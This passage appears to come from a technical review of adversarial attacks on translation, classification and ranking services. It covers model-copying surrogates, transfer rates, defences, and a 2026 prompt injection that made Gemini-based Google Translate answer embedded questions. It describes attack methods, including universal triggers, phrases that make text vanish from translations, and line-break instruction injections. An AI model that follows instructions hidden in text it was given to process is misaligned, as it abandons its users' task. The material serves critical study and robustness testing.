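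The estimate assumes small steps, so its top-ranked replacement may not be the best. The program therefore takes the 50 most promising tokens at each position, runs the copy on each resulting sentence, and keeps the replacement with the lowest actual loss. It then repeats the process on the new sentence. The team found that checking at least ten candidates was critical for good results. On a commercial service, each check would be a paid query.

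By changing the loss and the starting text, Wallace and colleagues made four kinds of attack:

- A targeted flip replaces some input tokens until one chosen word in the translation becomes another chosen word. The loss is low when the copy considers the wanted word likely at that place.
- Malicious nonsense starts from a threatening or vulgar sentence. The program replaces as many tokens as it can while the translation stays the same, so that gibberish produces a threat.
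- A universal trigger is a phrase that spoils the translation of any text it follows. The program starts with seven random tokens and averages the gradient over many sentences, so that the phrase does not depend on one of them.
- A suffix dropper is a phrase that disappears from the translation together with everything written after it.

Errors like the first kind had already caused harm without an attacker. The team mentions a person arrested after Facebook translated their Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", and a complaint that Google had turned "sad" into "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong.

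### What carried over to the services

For the targeted flips, the team chose 200 news sentences whose German translation contained a word with a listed opposite, and tried to make the translation use the opposite instead. The team barred the program from inserting the English for that opposite or its synonyms, because the new translation would then have been correct. The team also tested the nonsense attack on the same 200 sentences.

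| Attack | Service | Success on the copy | Tokens changed | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flip | Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22.0% |
| Targeted flip | Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12.0% |
| Targeted flip | Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| Malicious nonsense | Google | 88.0% | 34.3% | 17.5% |
| Malicious nonsense | Bing | 90.5% | 29.2% | 14.5% |
| Malicious nonsense | Systran | 91.0% | 37.4% | 11.0% |

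The copies were easy to fool, but most of the attacks that worked on them failed on the services themselves. A tester who reported the copy's results as Google's would have overstated the flips by a factor of about four.

In one published flip, a sentence that complains of heat "over 100°F" becomes "over 102°F", and Google's German version gives the temperature as 22 °C, which is mild. The slight change in meaning could not justify the new translation. The program replaced about a tenth of the tokens and did not have to preserve the sentence's meaning, so some of the other edits may have changed the correct translation. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence to Sequence Models* (2019) raises this problem about attacks on translators. The team does not report whether people checked the other edits.

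Wallace and colleagues may also have used the wrong denominator for their transfer rates. Under their definition, which is the usual one, the denominator should include only attacks that worked on the copy. For flips on Google, that is 87.5% of 200 sentences, or 175, but no whole number divided by 175 gives 22.0%. All six rates are multiples of half a percent, which suggests that the team divided by 200 instead. If so, 44 flips worked on Google, and the transfer rate by the stated definition is about 25%.

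Systran was the most vulnerable to flips but the least vulnerable to nonsense, so the rates do not give a single ranking of the services. The rates also do not follow the similarity of the copies, since Google's copy was the least similar to its service but its nonsense attacks transferred best. With only 200 sentences, chance can move each rate by several points. A low rate may also mean either a sturdier service or a worse copy.

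The team tried each universal attack on only one service, because these attacks took more computing and needed manual analysis. The universal trigger was the German word "Siehe" ("see") repeated seven times, and the team compared Systran's translation of each sentence before and after adding it. The BLEU score between the two translations was 5.46, so almost nothing of the original translation was left. The scoring did not penalise extra words, so a system that translated the sentence as before and then added a translation of the trigger would have scored 100.

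Two control phrases of seven random tokens each gave 62.2 and 58.8. Meaningless additions therefore disrupted Systran's translations a good deal, but the trigger did far more damage. The attack on the digit classifiers lacked this kind of control. However, the trigger repeated a single word while the controls were random tokens, so repeating some other word seven times might have done as much damage.

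The suffix dropper worked on Bing in 76 of 100 cases. Each sentence joined one of ten harmless openings, such as a definition of tennis, to one of ten endings that resembled secret messages, with the trigger phrase between them. In the successful cases, the phrase and the secret message either vanished from the German text or became punctuation. Because the test reused its openings and endings, it gives less evidence than 100 unrelated sentences would. The team does not report how often Bing dropped text after a random phrase.

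These attacks worked in April 2020, and the rates apply to the services as they were then. The team later deleted the copies and the data, so nobody can try the same copies on later versions.

### Did the tests need a copy?

To see whether copying had helped, Wallace and colleagues ran the search on another large Transformer, trained on the same English sentences as the copies but paired with public human translations instead of translations from a service. Attacks made on this model transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, which the team describes as about half the rate for attacks made on their copy.

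They do not say which attack produced the public model's 8.8% rate. That rate is about half the copy's 17.5% for the nonsense attack but only 40% of the copy's 22% for targeted flips, so "half" fits the nonsense attack. The 8.8% may also be based on a different number of sentences, because it does not correspond to a whole number out of 200.

The comparison is otherwise well designed. The two models had the same architecture and source sentences, so the difference between them comes from Google's translations. If the 8.8% does refer to nonsense, and to roughly 200 attempts, the gap is probably too large to be chance. The comparison shows that copying made the attack on Google about twice as effective, but the team did not repeat it for Bing or Systran.

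Transfer between systems that did not copy each other is often poor. Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase*, tested eight public translation systems on 1,418 English news sentences. For each sentence, their program generated up to 1,000 paraphrases and picked one that stayed close to the original but changed the translation a lot. They judged the result with a success score:

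S = 1 + (relative loss of translation quality) − (loss of similarity in the source)

If an edit reduces the similarity to the original sentence from 1 to 0.93 and the quality of the translation drops by 10%, then S = 1 + 0.10 − 0.07 = 1.03. An attack counted as a success only if S was above 1, meaning that translation quality fell by more than similarity to the original sentence.

Each of the eight systems failed under the attacks made for it. The team then tried each set of attacks on the other seven systems, making 56 combinations. When the program could use human translations to choose its edits, the average S was above 1 in 16 combinations. Without human translations, which a real attacker would rarely have, it was above 1 in only 2.

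The averages make transfer look rarer than it was. Even without human translations, 35% of individual sentences scored above 1 on a system the attack was not made for. Attacks also transferred better when they were chosen for their average effect on seven systems and then tried on the eighth. These succeeded on 4 of 8 systems without human translations and on 7 of 8 with them. A tester who can't copy a service might therefore search for attacks on several public models at once.

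An attacker can also combine a public model with a few queries to the target. *TransFool* (2023) computed gradients on one open translator and queried the target only to check whether the attack had succeeded. The target was a different open translator, treated as a black box. The attack needed 23 to 36 queries per sentence and succeeded on 63 to 70% of sentences, depending on the language. An older attack that relied on queries alone needed 1,262 to 1,782 per sentence and succeeded on 40 to 56%.

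These rates are much higher than those for the copied services, but *TransFool* used a much looser definition of success. It required only that the BLEU score, measured against the human translation of the original sentence, fall by more than half. When one of its edits changed "Oregon" to "Quebec", even a perfect translation of the new sentence would have lost some overlap with the old reference, although the translator also left out the beginning of the sentence. A targeted flip is much harder because it has to produce one particular wrong word.

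For nonsense inputs, a tester may not need a surrogate. In *Translate your gibberish*, Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023) searched the Google, DeepL and Yandex translators directly, in both directions between Russian and English. They found meaningless inputs with wrong or offensive translations, and ordinary-looking phrases that the services refused to translate. Copying is more useful for finding universal phrases, because each step of that search uses gradients from many sentences. But Wallace and colleagues reported only a single figure on the benefit of copying, and they did not try improving the transferred attacks with a few extra queries to the service.

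### Returning altered translations

Wallace and colleagues also designed a defence that makes a service harder to copy. Most sentences have several good translations, so the provider can return the one that is least useful for training a copy.

When a copy trains on a sentence and its translation y, it adjusts its weights along a gradient g. A different translation ỹ would give a different gradient g̃. The provider looks for the translation that maximises:

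2 × (1 − cos(g̃, g))

This value is 0 if both translations push the copy's weights in the same direction, 2 if the directions are at right angles, and 4 if they are opposite. It uses gradients with respect to the copy's weights, whereas the transfer formula uses gradients with respect to the input.

The provider does not know the copy's weights, so it estimates the gradients with ten translation models of its own, stopped at different stages of training. For each sentence, it generates 100 alternative translations and discards those too far from its normal output by BLEU. It then returns the remaining translation whose gradient differs most in direction from that of the normal translation. If the difference is small or no alternative is close enough, it returns the normal translation, which happened for 62 to 73% of sentences.

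The alternatives can look harmless. For one German sentence, the normal output was "other places in the country had similar rooms", and an alternative that only added "some" at the start turned the gradient by 24 degrees.

The team tested the defence on their simulated German-to-English service. They required a BLEU score of at least 90, 80 or 70 between the altered and normal translations, where a lower minimum allows bigger changes. They measured transfer with nonsense attacks on 400 sentences.

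| Minimum match with normal output | Similarity of copy and service | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

Even without copying, two translators trained on separate halves of the data had a transfer rate of 11.5%. Copying therefore added about 26.5 percentage points, and the strictest setting removed 11 of them, or roughly 40%.

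The similarity score is a poor guide to transfer here. At the strictest setting, the copy was less similar to the service than the two models with different random seeds were to each other, yet more than a quarter of the attacks transferred. The team does not say whether they measured this similarity against the altered translations or the normal ones. Either way, a provider who looked only at similarity would have overestimated the defence's effectiveness.

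The defence also makes the translations worse for honest customers. In the example that Wallace and colleagues give, the provider's BLEU score fell by 0.8 points, from 34.6 to 33.8, while the copy's fell by 1.8, from 34.5 to 32.7. The provider also has to generate and compare 100 translations for every sentence, which takes extra computing time.

The test may also overstate how well the defence works. The copier used the same architecture and sentences as the service, and trained on the altered translations without trying to detect or correct them. Wallace and colleagues did not test the defence against someone who knew about it.

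They also mention simpler measures. A provider can limit free requests, which many demonstration pages did not do at the time, or use a language model to recognise nonsense inputs by their bad grammar. Such a filter would miss a targeted flip that leaves the sentence grammatical. A request limit would slow anyone collecting 4.5 million translations but hardly affect a tester who starts from a public model and needs a few dozen queries per sentence.

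## Surrogates for services that return only labels or rankings

A surrogate for a translation service is trained on whole sentences. A reply from a two-label classifier reveals much less, since it only rules out one alternative. A ranking of ten search results reveals more than a label does, because it is one of 3,628,800 possible orders. Several teams have measured how good a surrogate trained on labels or rankings can get, mostly by copying models they had trained or downloaded themselves.

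### Copying a text classifier

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, trained BERT models to stand in for paid services. To copy these models, they sent them either text from Wikipedia or random strings of words, then trained another BERT model on the replies. They assumed that the copier had none of the target's training data. The table shows the results with Wikipedia text for three tasks: judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a paragraph. Agreement, which Jagielski and colleagues call fidelity, is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the target give the same label.

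| Task | Queries | Estimated price | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy (from scores) | Copy's accuracy (from labels) | Agreement (from scores) | Agreement (from labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Inference | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 66.0% | 72.5% | 73.0% |

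Hiding the scores made little difference to either measure. But agreement is high partly because both models are usually right, and a tester cares most about the target's mistakes. With only two labels, we can calculate how many of these the copy repeated. If both models are wrong on a share b of the texts, they give the same label there, so:

agreement = 1 − (target's error rate) − (copy's error rate) + 2b

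The sentiment copy trained on labels agreed with the target on 94.2% of the texts. The target was wrong on 6.9% and the copy on 8.7%, so if b is the share both got wrong, 94.2% = 100% − 6.9% − 8.7% + 2b, and b is 4.9%. The copy therefore repeated about 71% of the target's mistakes, and the copy trained on scores repeated about 75%. Some of this overlap would occur without copying, because any model will tend to misclassify the hardest reviews, and Krishna and colleagues give no figure for an independent model.

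A sentiment copy trained with a tenth of the queries, about 6,700, still reached 89.6% accuracy. Random words also worked if there were enough of them, reaching 90.1% with the full number of queries. BERT has already learned a great deal about language from public text, so the copy only has to learn the target's decisions. A question-answering copy built on a network without this pretraining scored 58.9 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 86.1 for a BERT copy.

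The copies were much less faithful on strange inputs. The question-answering copy's answers had an overlap of 86.6 with the target's on ordinary questions, but 59.2 on new questions of the artificial kind used for copying. Five models trained separately on the same real data had an average overlap of 53.0 with each other on such artificial questions, so copying added only about six points. Jagielski and colleagues found a similar gap between ordinary and adversarial pictures.

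### From a copied classifier to a transferred attack

He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, directly measured whether attacks built on a copy transfer to the target. Their targets were four BERT models of their own, two for sentiment and two for topics. They trained copies on the targets' answers to Amazon reviews or news articles, which came from different collections than the targets' training data. The number of queries ranged from 7,098 to about 520,000, which would have cost $7 to $520 at Google's prices. They then used each copy's gradients to find the most influential words in a text, added typos to those words, and sent the altered text to the target.

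To test a defence, they also trained copies on labels alone. The transfer columns give the share of altered texts that the target mislabelled.

| Texts | Copy's accuracy (from scores) | Copy's accuracy (from labels) | Transfer (from scores) | Transfer (from labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 85.3% | 84.6% | 48.6% | 40.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 94.1% | 93.7% | 35.5% | 21.6% |
| News topics | 90.5% | 90.0% | 47.5% | 33.0% |
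| Blog topics | 88.2% | 85.6% | 64.9% | 51.4% |

Without scores, the copies were almost as accurate, but transfer fell by 8 to 15 percentage points. Transfer probably fell because a label alone, unlike a score, doesn't show how close a text lies to the boundary between two labels. In another test that fits this explanation, He and colleagues flattened the scores so that unlikely labels received larger numbers, and transfer rose on all four datasets. Hiding scores therefore hinders someone who wants to attack the service, though it may not stop someone who wants a free replacement for it. Krishna and colleagues had concluded from accuracy that hiding scores is not a viable defence.

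The type of model also matters much more for transfer than for accuracy. On the news texts, the copies' accuracy ranged from 89.3% to 91.0% across eight combinations of target and surrogate. Transfer ranged from 27.7%, when a small BERT model copied a large RoBERTa model (a related type), to 59.3%, when a large BERT model copied another large BERT model. Testers therefore can't tell from a copy's accuracy alone whether it will be a useful surrogate.

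These transfer rates may include mistakes that the typos did not cause. The Trustpilot target mislabelled 14.5% of unaltered reviews, and He and colleagues do not say that they removed such texts first. They compared their attack with TextBugger, TextFooler and DeepWordBug, which mostly transferred less well. Because they ran all four attacks on the copies, the comparison does not show whether copying the target helped. To test that, they would have needed a surrogate that had not learned from the target, like the public model that Wallace and colleagues used as a control for Google Translate.

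### Copies that outperform the service

Xu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Student Surpasses Teacher*, copied the live sentiment services of Google and IBM. They sent the services short film reviews and sentences from financial documents, trained BERT models on the returned scores, and measured accuracy against human labels.

| Source of the scores | Film reviews, service | Film reviews, copy | Financial text, service | Financial text, copy |
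|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 84.62% | 88.26% | 68.35% | 83.85% |
| IBM | 87.26% | 89.17% | 58.73% | 85.01% |
| Both | | 89.75% | | 89.82% |

The financial test used 1,968 queries per service, 1,413 for training and the rest for tuning and testing. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to specialisation, since the copy was trained on the same kind of text it would later classify. Combining two services helped further because they make partly different mistakes. In a separate test on models the team had trained themselves, copies trained on labels instead of scores performed at most 2.3 percentage points worse.

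For testing, though, a copy that is more accurate than the service is a poor imitation of it. The combined copy was right on 89.82% of the financial sentences and Google on 68.35%, so the two agreed on at most 78.53% of them. The copy agreed with IBM on at most 68.9%.

The tester could find some of the services' mistakes without an attack by looking at the sentences on which the copy and the service disagree. On these sentences, the copy was right more often than Google. Xu and colleagues did not test whether edits that fool the copy also fool the service, leaving that for later work. Training on two services might help these edits transfer if the copy picks up weaknesses the services share, or hinder transfer by making the copy less like either one.

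### Learning from the order of search results

Many search systems first collect candidates with a fast keyword search and then sort them with a slower neural network. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) copied two such networks, MiniLM and BERT-Large, using only the order of the results. Both are public models for ranking short passages. The researchers took their training questions from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing queries, and each question had up to 1,000 candidate passages.

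From each ranking, the team took the top 25 passages and four lower ones and formed about 400 pairs in which one passage ranked above the other. The 6,980 questions yielded roughly 2.7 million pairs in total. A single search query therefore gives the copy hundreds of training examples, compared with one from a query to a classifier.

The copy assigns each passage a score s for how well it answers the question. For a pair in which the target ranked passage i above passage j, the training loss is essentially:

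loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)) )

If the copy scores the passages 2.0 and 0.5, in the same order as the target, the loss is 0.20. If it swaps the two scores, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes them towards the target's order without needing the target's own scores.

The copy of MiniLM shared 77.0% of its top ten results with the original, and the copy of BERT-Large shared 71.3%. Two rankers that the team trained identically except for the random seed shared 75.3%. As with the translators, the copies were about as close to their targets as two independently trained models are to each other.

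For the attack, the team drew 100 questions from another collection and took the five lowest-ranked passages for each. They put six words in front of every passage and checked how far it rose in the ranking. A program chose the words one at a time, searching for words that read fluently, fit the passage and raised the score the copy gave it.

| Text added | Target | Passages that rose | Average rise | Reached top 100 | Reached top 20 |
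|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six words found on the copy of MiniLM | MiniLM | 92.2% | 373 places | 15.2% | 4.6% |
| Six words found on the copy of BERT-Large | BERT-Large | 93.8% | 417 places | 21.6% | 7.2% |
| Six words found on the copy of BERT-Large | MiniLM | 92.8% | 269 places | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| The question itself | MiniLM | 100% | 945 places | 89.8% | 68.4% |

The share of passages that rose is a weak measure of success, because a passage near the bottom has little room to fall. Words chosen with HotFlip raised 75.2% of passages on MiniLM, but only by 12 places on average and never into the top 100. The last column is the most important measure because few users look beyond the first page of results. The attack rarely succeeded by that measure.

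Adding the question to the passage was far more effective than adding the six chosen words, but it was easy to spot. Three annotators judged that only 10% of passages with the added question looked normal, compared with 70% of those with the six words. An attacker would therefore need the copy only to get past readers or spam filters.

Copying MiniLM improved the attack. With the copy, 10.2% of passages reached MiniLM's top 50, compared with 2.4% with a ranker trained only on public data. The public ranker was trained on the same collection as MiniLM, so the gap is good evidence that MiniLM's rankings contained useful extra information.

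Liu, Kang and colleagues found a weakness in two downloadable rankers, but they did not test a live search engine. They gave their altered passages directly to the ranker, whereas a real engine would first have to find them with its initial search. An attack on a commercial search service could therefore do better or worse.

### Fifty labels from a language model

A company can now build a classifier by asking a general language model to choose from a list of labels. Such a model sometimes returns a label that isn't on the list, such as "happy" when the options include "joy". Other classifiers return several labels at once. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, designed an attack for both cases, which they call TDOA (Textual Dynamic Outputs Attack). It needs no scores and works as follows:

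- The tester sends 50 texts to the service and records the labels.
- A public language model turns each text and its labels into vectors, which the program joins together.
- A standard clustering method, K-means, sorts the 50 joined vectors into three groups, so that texts with similar meanings and labels end up together.
- The tester trains a small surrogate to predict a text's group.
- For each text to be attacked, the program finds the group whose average text vector is farthest from the text's own vector.
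- The program replaces words with synonyms to push the text towards that group, and sends the result to the service.

To decide which words to replace, the program calculates a priority for each word w:

priority of w = P(farthest group | text without w) − P(farthest group | text)

P is the probability that the surrogate gives to the farthest group. Suppose the groups correspond roughly to anger, sadness and joy, and the text is the earlier complaint, "The soup was cold and the waiter never came back." The farthest group is joy, which has a probability of 0.06. Removing "cold" raises this to 0.14, so the priority of "cold" is 0.08. Removing "never" instead raises it to 0.10, so the priority of "never" is 0.04. The program therefore starts with "cold". If replacing "cold" with "chilly" raises the probability of joy to 0.09 and replacing it with "cool" raises it to 0.16, the program keeps "cool"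 and moves on to "never". It stops when the surrogate's predicted group changes or the similarity to the original text falls to 0.94.

In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled tweets with one of six emotions and sentences from film reviews with one of five degrees of sentiment. When allowed five attempts per text, the program sent its five best versions and succeeded if any of them changed the label.

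| Target | Texts | Success with one attempt | Success with five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Tweets | 40.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Tweets | 50.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | Film reviews | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Film reviews | 50.8% | 80.7% |

On average, one attempt succeeded on 45.5% of the tweets and 41.4% of the reviews. Wang and colleagues report that five attempts succeeded on an average of 69.43% of the tweets and 69.37% of the reviews, but the review figures in their table average 68.4%. The best rival attack, which used the services' replies to guide its search, succeeded 55.6 to 66.8% of the time but needed 12 to 17 queries per text. Two other rival attacks have the same success rate, similarity and query count for GPT-4.1 on both sets of texts. This is probably a copying error, so those comparisons are unreliable.

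The success rates probably overstate how often the models failed. Any change of label counts as a success, even a move from "negative" to "very negative" that a stronger synonym justifies. Wang and colleagues report no human check of the altered texts. They also report no control in which they sent the unaltered texts again, although language models can give different answers to the same request. If each repeat had a 10% chance of producing a new label, 41% of unaltered texts would get a new label at least once in five repeats.

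TDOA's surrogate seems to help, but the evidence doesn't show why. When the team replaced it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, the success rate fell by an average of 22.95%. If this means percentage points, the rate dropped from 43.5% to about 20.5%. Claude had not learned from the target's labels, did not use the three groups, and normally returns text instead of the probabilities that the search relies on, so any of these differences could have contributed to the drop. A better control would be to train the same small surrogate on the same 50 texts with human labels, which both datasets already have.

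There are other reasons to doubt that the surrogate learned much about GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The team updated its weights only six times, because 50 texts in batches of 32 make two batches and they went through the texts three times. They also tried several ways of turning texts and labels into vectors, including a simple code that carries no information about meaning, but success stayed between 40 and 50% and no method was consistently better.

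Choosing the farthest group raised success on the tweets from 37.1% to 45.5%. Average success over both sets of texts also rose with more groups, from 38.0% with two to 50.4% with four. But the altered texts became less similar to the originals, so part of that gain may come from larger changes in meaning.

For classifiers that return several labels, Wang and colleagues measured the share of the original labels that an attack removed. If a text gets "joy", "love" and "surprise" before the attack and only "joy" after it, the attack scores two thirds. One attempt removed 29 to 53% of the labels on three public models. The measure doesn't count new labels, so an attack that leaves "joy" in place and adds "anger" scores zero.

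### What "one query per text" leaves out

Wang and colleagues list TDOA's cost as one query per text, or five for the stronger version. This leaves out the 50 queries that provided the surrogate's training data. If a tester attacks N texts with k attempts each, the full cost per text is:

queries per text = k + 50/N

| Texts attacked | Total, one attempt | Per text | Total, five attempts | Per text |
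|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 6.0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 550 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 1.05 | 5,050 | 5.05 |

When the training queries are counted, TDOA with one attempt uses six times the stated number of queries for 10 texts, but only 5% more for 1,000. One rival attack needed no training and used 6.8 queries per text on GPT-4o with the tweets. TDOA uses fewer queries in total than this attack when there are nine or more texts.

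The tester also needs the service's original label for each text to tell whether the label changed. This adds at most one query per text, which brings the total for 100 texts to up to 2.5 queries each. The tester can avoid up to 50 of these added queries by attacking the same texts used to train the surrogate.

The omission would matter much more for the other copies. He and colleagues used about 112,000 queries to copy their news classifier. For 1,000 attacked texts, that is about 113 queries per text, including the final attempt. Copying their blog classifier took 7,098 queries, or about eight per text on the same basis. The ranking copy took roughly 7,000 searches. For an attack on 500 passages, that is 14 searches per passage before the tester tried any altered passages.

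A surrogate trained only on public data needs no training queries to the target. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), the attacker makes one altered text per original without querying the target, then tests it there once. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines four public types of classifier and weights them differently in different runs, because an attacker can't know which one most resembles the target. It also favors altered texts that still fool the surrogates after a further small change, because a text that works only in one exact wording is less likely to fool the target.

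The surrogate attack tried up to ten versions of each of 100 Yelp reviews on the live sentiment services of Alibaba and Google. Of the reviews that each service had first classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 64.1% for Alibaba and 75.3% for Google. Attacks that searched the services directly, with 100 queries per review, reached at most 59.8% for Alibaba and 37.1% for Google. The surrogates were trained on reviews from the same collection as the test texts, an advantage that a tester of a more specialised service might not have.

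Liu, Xu and colleagues use ten queries per text for any number of texts, because their limit counts all ten attempts and their method needs no training queries. TDOA with five attempts goes from ten queries per text to about five as the number of texts grows, but it reaches the lower figure only if the service stays the same throughout. If the provider replaces the model during a test, the tester may need another 50 queries to retrain TDOA's surrogate, or another 112,000 for a copy like the one of the news classifier.

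## Google Translate after its move to a large language model

Large language models can answer questions and follow instructions as well as translate, so a translator built on one may mistakenly respond to a text instead of translating it. Google began using its Gemini language model in Translate in late 2025. By February 2026, users had found that the service sometimes followed instructions in the text it was supposed to translate. The 2020 attacks on Google, Bing and Systran caused wrong or missing translations but did not make a translator carry out a different task.

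### A new model behind the same page

In November 2025, Google began offering some iPhone users a choice between "Advanced" mode, the default, and "Fast" mode, as Fla (2025) reported in *Google Translate adds fast and advanced model picker for text translation*. According to PhoneArena, Advanced mode at first worked only between English and either Spanish or French. The larger change followed on 12 December, when Yao (2025) announced in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* that Gemini would improve the translation of idioms, slang and local expressions. The rollout began in the US and India, on the web and in the apps, for translation between English and nearly 20 languages.

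Google announced this switch, unlike some earlier updates to Perspective. But it did not specify the Gemini model in the announcement, and users can't tell from a translation which model produced it.

### Answers instead of translations

A Tumblr user called Argumate posted the first screenshots of Google Translate answering questions instead of translating them. On 7 February 2026, a member of the discussion forum LessWrong repeated the tests and described them in *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026). The tester typed a question in Chinese and, on a new line, an English request to answer it in the translation. When the tester asked what 2 + 2 is, Translate returned "(4)". A correct translation would have given the question in English and left the second line, already in English, unchanged.

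Security researchers call this a prompt injection, meaning an input containing instructions that make a language model depart from its assigned task. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, explain that systems built on language models typically insert the user's text into a prompt that already contains instructions. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens and must distinguish the command from the text. A translator trained only on sentences and their translations has not learned to answer questions, so it translates an instruction like any other sentence.

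The LessWrong tester used Firefox on Windows, was logged into a Google account, and connected through Chicago. The trick worked when translating from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French into English. It failed when translating from English into other languages, when the instruction was in French, German or Japanese, and when the question and instruction were on the same line. Rewording the instruction also seemed to stop it, although a commenter later got a differently worded request to work. One question got an answer only about half the time, so a few failures with a new wording are weak evidence that the wording doesn't work.

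Other people's results varied:

- One commenter could reproduce the failure only with automatic language detection. The tester did not remember needing it.
- Another could not reproduce it on 10 February with either automatic detection or a chosen language.
- A third failed in Chrome on an Android phone.
- A fourth succeeded in Firefox on a desktop computer, but not when the browser identified itself as a phone.

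The last result suggests that Google was sending desktop and mobile users to different translators. The difference could also be due to chance, because the commenters do not say how often they tried. If an attack works half the time, a single attempt will often fail, but five independent attempts will all fail only about 3% of the time.

Location may also have mattered. hi-tech.ua's *Google Translate has a chatbot mode powered by artificial intelligence* reported that users could trigger the behaviour by switching to a US internet address and translating from Japanese or Chinese into English. This fits the initial release in the US and India, but it doesn't explain why the same person got different results by imitating a phone.

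Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (9 February 2026) provides the best evidence that the new model caused the failure. It reported that only Advanced mode gave chat replies instead of translations, and that switching to the older "Classic" mode avoided them. The article does not give the number of attempts, so this evidence is weaker than a test that sent the same inputs repeatedly to both modes would be.

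Asking Translate about itself did not establish which model it used. Its output described it as a large language model trained by Google when the LessWrong tester asked, but as a teacher when a commenter did. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that the output also named Gemini 1.5 Pro as the model, but considers that answer unreliable.

Google had not commented publicly when Android Authority published its article, and none of these reports mentions a fix. The LessWrong tester considered reporting the problem to Google but did not, because Google excludes prompt injections from its reward programme for AI security flaws. Some later attempts to reproduce the trick may have failed because Google had fixed it, or equally because the model, location or device was different.

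### Why word changes and BLEU would miss this

Word edits like TextBugger's would hardly ever produce a separate line asking the translator to do something else. Testing on an imitation model would probably not help either, because a copy trained on ordinary sentences, as Wallace and colleagues' copies were, would have no examples of Translate answering a question. An attack that needs this behaviour would fail on the copy even if it worked on the real service.

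BLEU would barely change if "(4)" replaced one translated line in a long document. When the score does fall, it doesn't show whether the service obeyed an instruction or just translated badly. In 2024 tests, for example, Miceli-Barone and Sun requested Russian translations of English questions, each preceded by an instruction to answer the question instead of translating it. GPT-4 scored 26.5 BLEU and CUNI-DS, a specialised translation model, scored 24.4. But a smaller GPT-4 model, used as the judge, classified 78.5% of GPT-4's outputs as answers, compared with 8.6% of CUNI-DS's.

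The two researchers tested systems from that year's WMT, an annual machine translation competition, including four anonymous commercial translators. They sent plain questions as a control and five kinds of prompt injection. The table gives the share of outputs that the judge classified as answers, averaged over all language pairs. In the last column, the input contained a finished translation followed by a new instruction, to make the model act as if its first task were over.

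| Type of system | Plain question | Direct instruction | Instruction after a finished translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 6% | 46% | 39% |
| Language models trained for translation | 6% | 26% | 31% |
| Commercial translators | 7% | 14% | 32% |

The control matters because the judge found "answers" even when nobody had asked for any. For direct instructions, the commercial translators' rate of "answers" was only seven percentage points above the control's.

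The last column probably overstates the failures. On English-to-Russian translation, the judge classified 65% of one commercial translator's outputs as answers and fewer than 1% as translations. But 99.8% of the outputs ended in a question mark, and their BLEU score was 62.1, higher than the 55.4 for plain questions. Outputs so close to the reference translation were probably translations. Miceli-Barone and Sun acknowledge that their judge made mistakes, and they did not have people check the outputs.

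A 2024 test found that commercial translators were among the most robust systems. That result is weak evidence about Translate in 2026, because Google has since changed the model. The test also used only single-line inputs, while the LessWrong tester needed a line break.

A better test would send each question alone, then with a harmless second line, and then with an instruction as the second line. The judge would sort the outputs into translations, answers and other errors, such as missing text. Questions like 2 + 2 make this easier, because "4" should not appear in a faithful translation. The main result would be the share of requests that produced an answer, compared with the same share in the controls. The tester would have to repeat each request and record the date, mode, language settings, device and location.

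Google's paid interface would allow a cleaner comparison, because Google Cloud's *Translate text* lets customers choose between an older neural translation model, a language model made for translation, and Gemini. A tester could send identical inputs to all three, though the results would not necessarily apply to the public website. The LessWrong tester did not try the paid interface, document translation or website translation, where an instruction hidden in a page could affect every visitor who translates it.

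### Training a model to write difficult sentences

Current research on hard inputs for translation mostly looks for ordinary mistranslations. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite English sentences so that machine translation systems would translate them less well. They measured translation quality with a version of COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation. This version compares the translation with the source, without a reference translation.

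The rewriting model was Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights anyone can download. For each sentence, it wrote several versions, and the training program gave each one a reward. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, then made versions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts:

| Part | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 5 × the fall in COMET, kept between −2 and 2 | 1.0 |
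| Meaning | 0.5 if the similarity to the original is at least 0.70, otherwise −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Acceptable English | −1 to 1, from a trained classifier | 0.5 |
| Length | Highest near the original length, and −2 below half or above double | 0.4 |
| Grammar | 1 − 2 log(1 + number of errors), but at least −2 | 0.2 |

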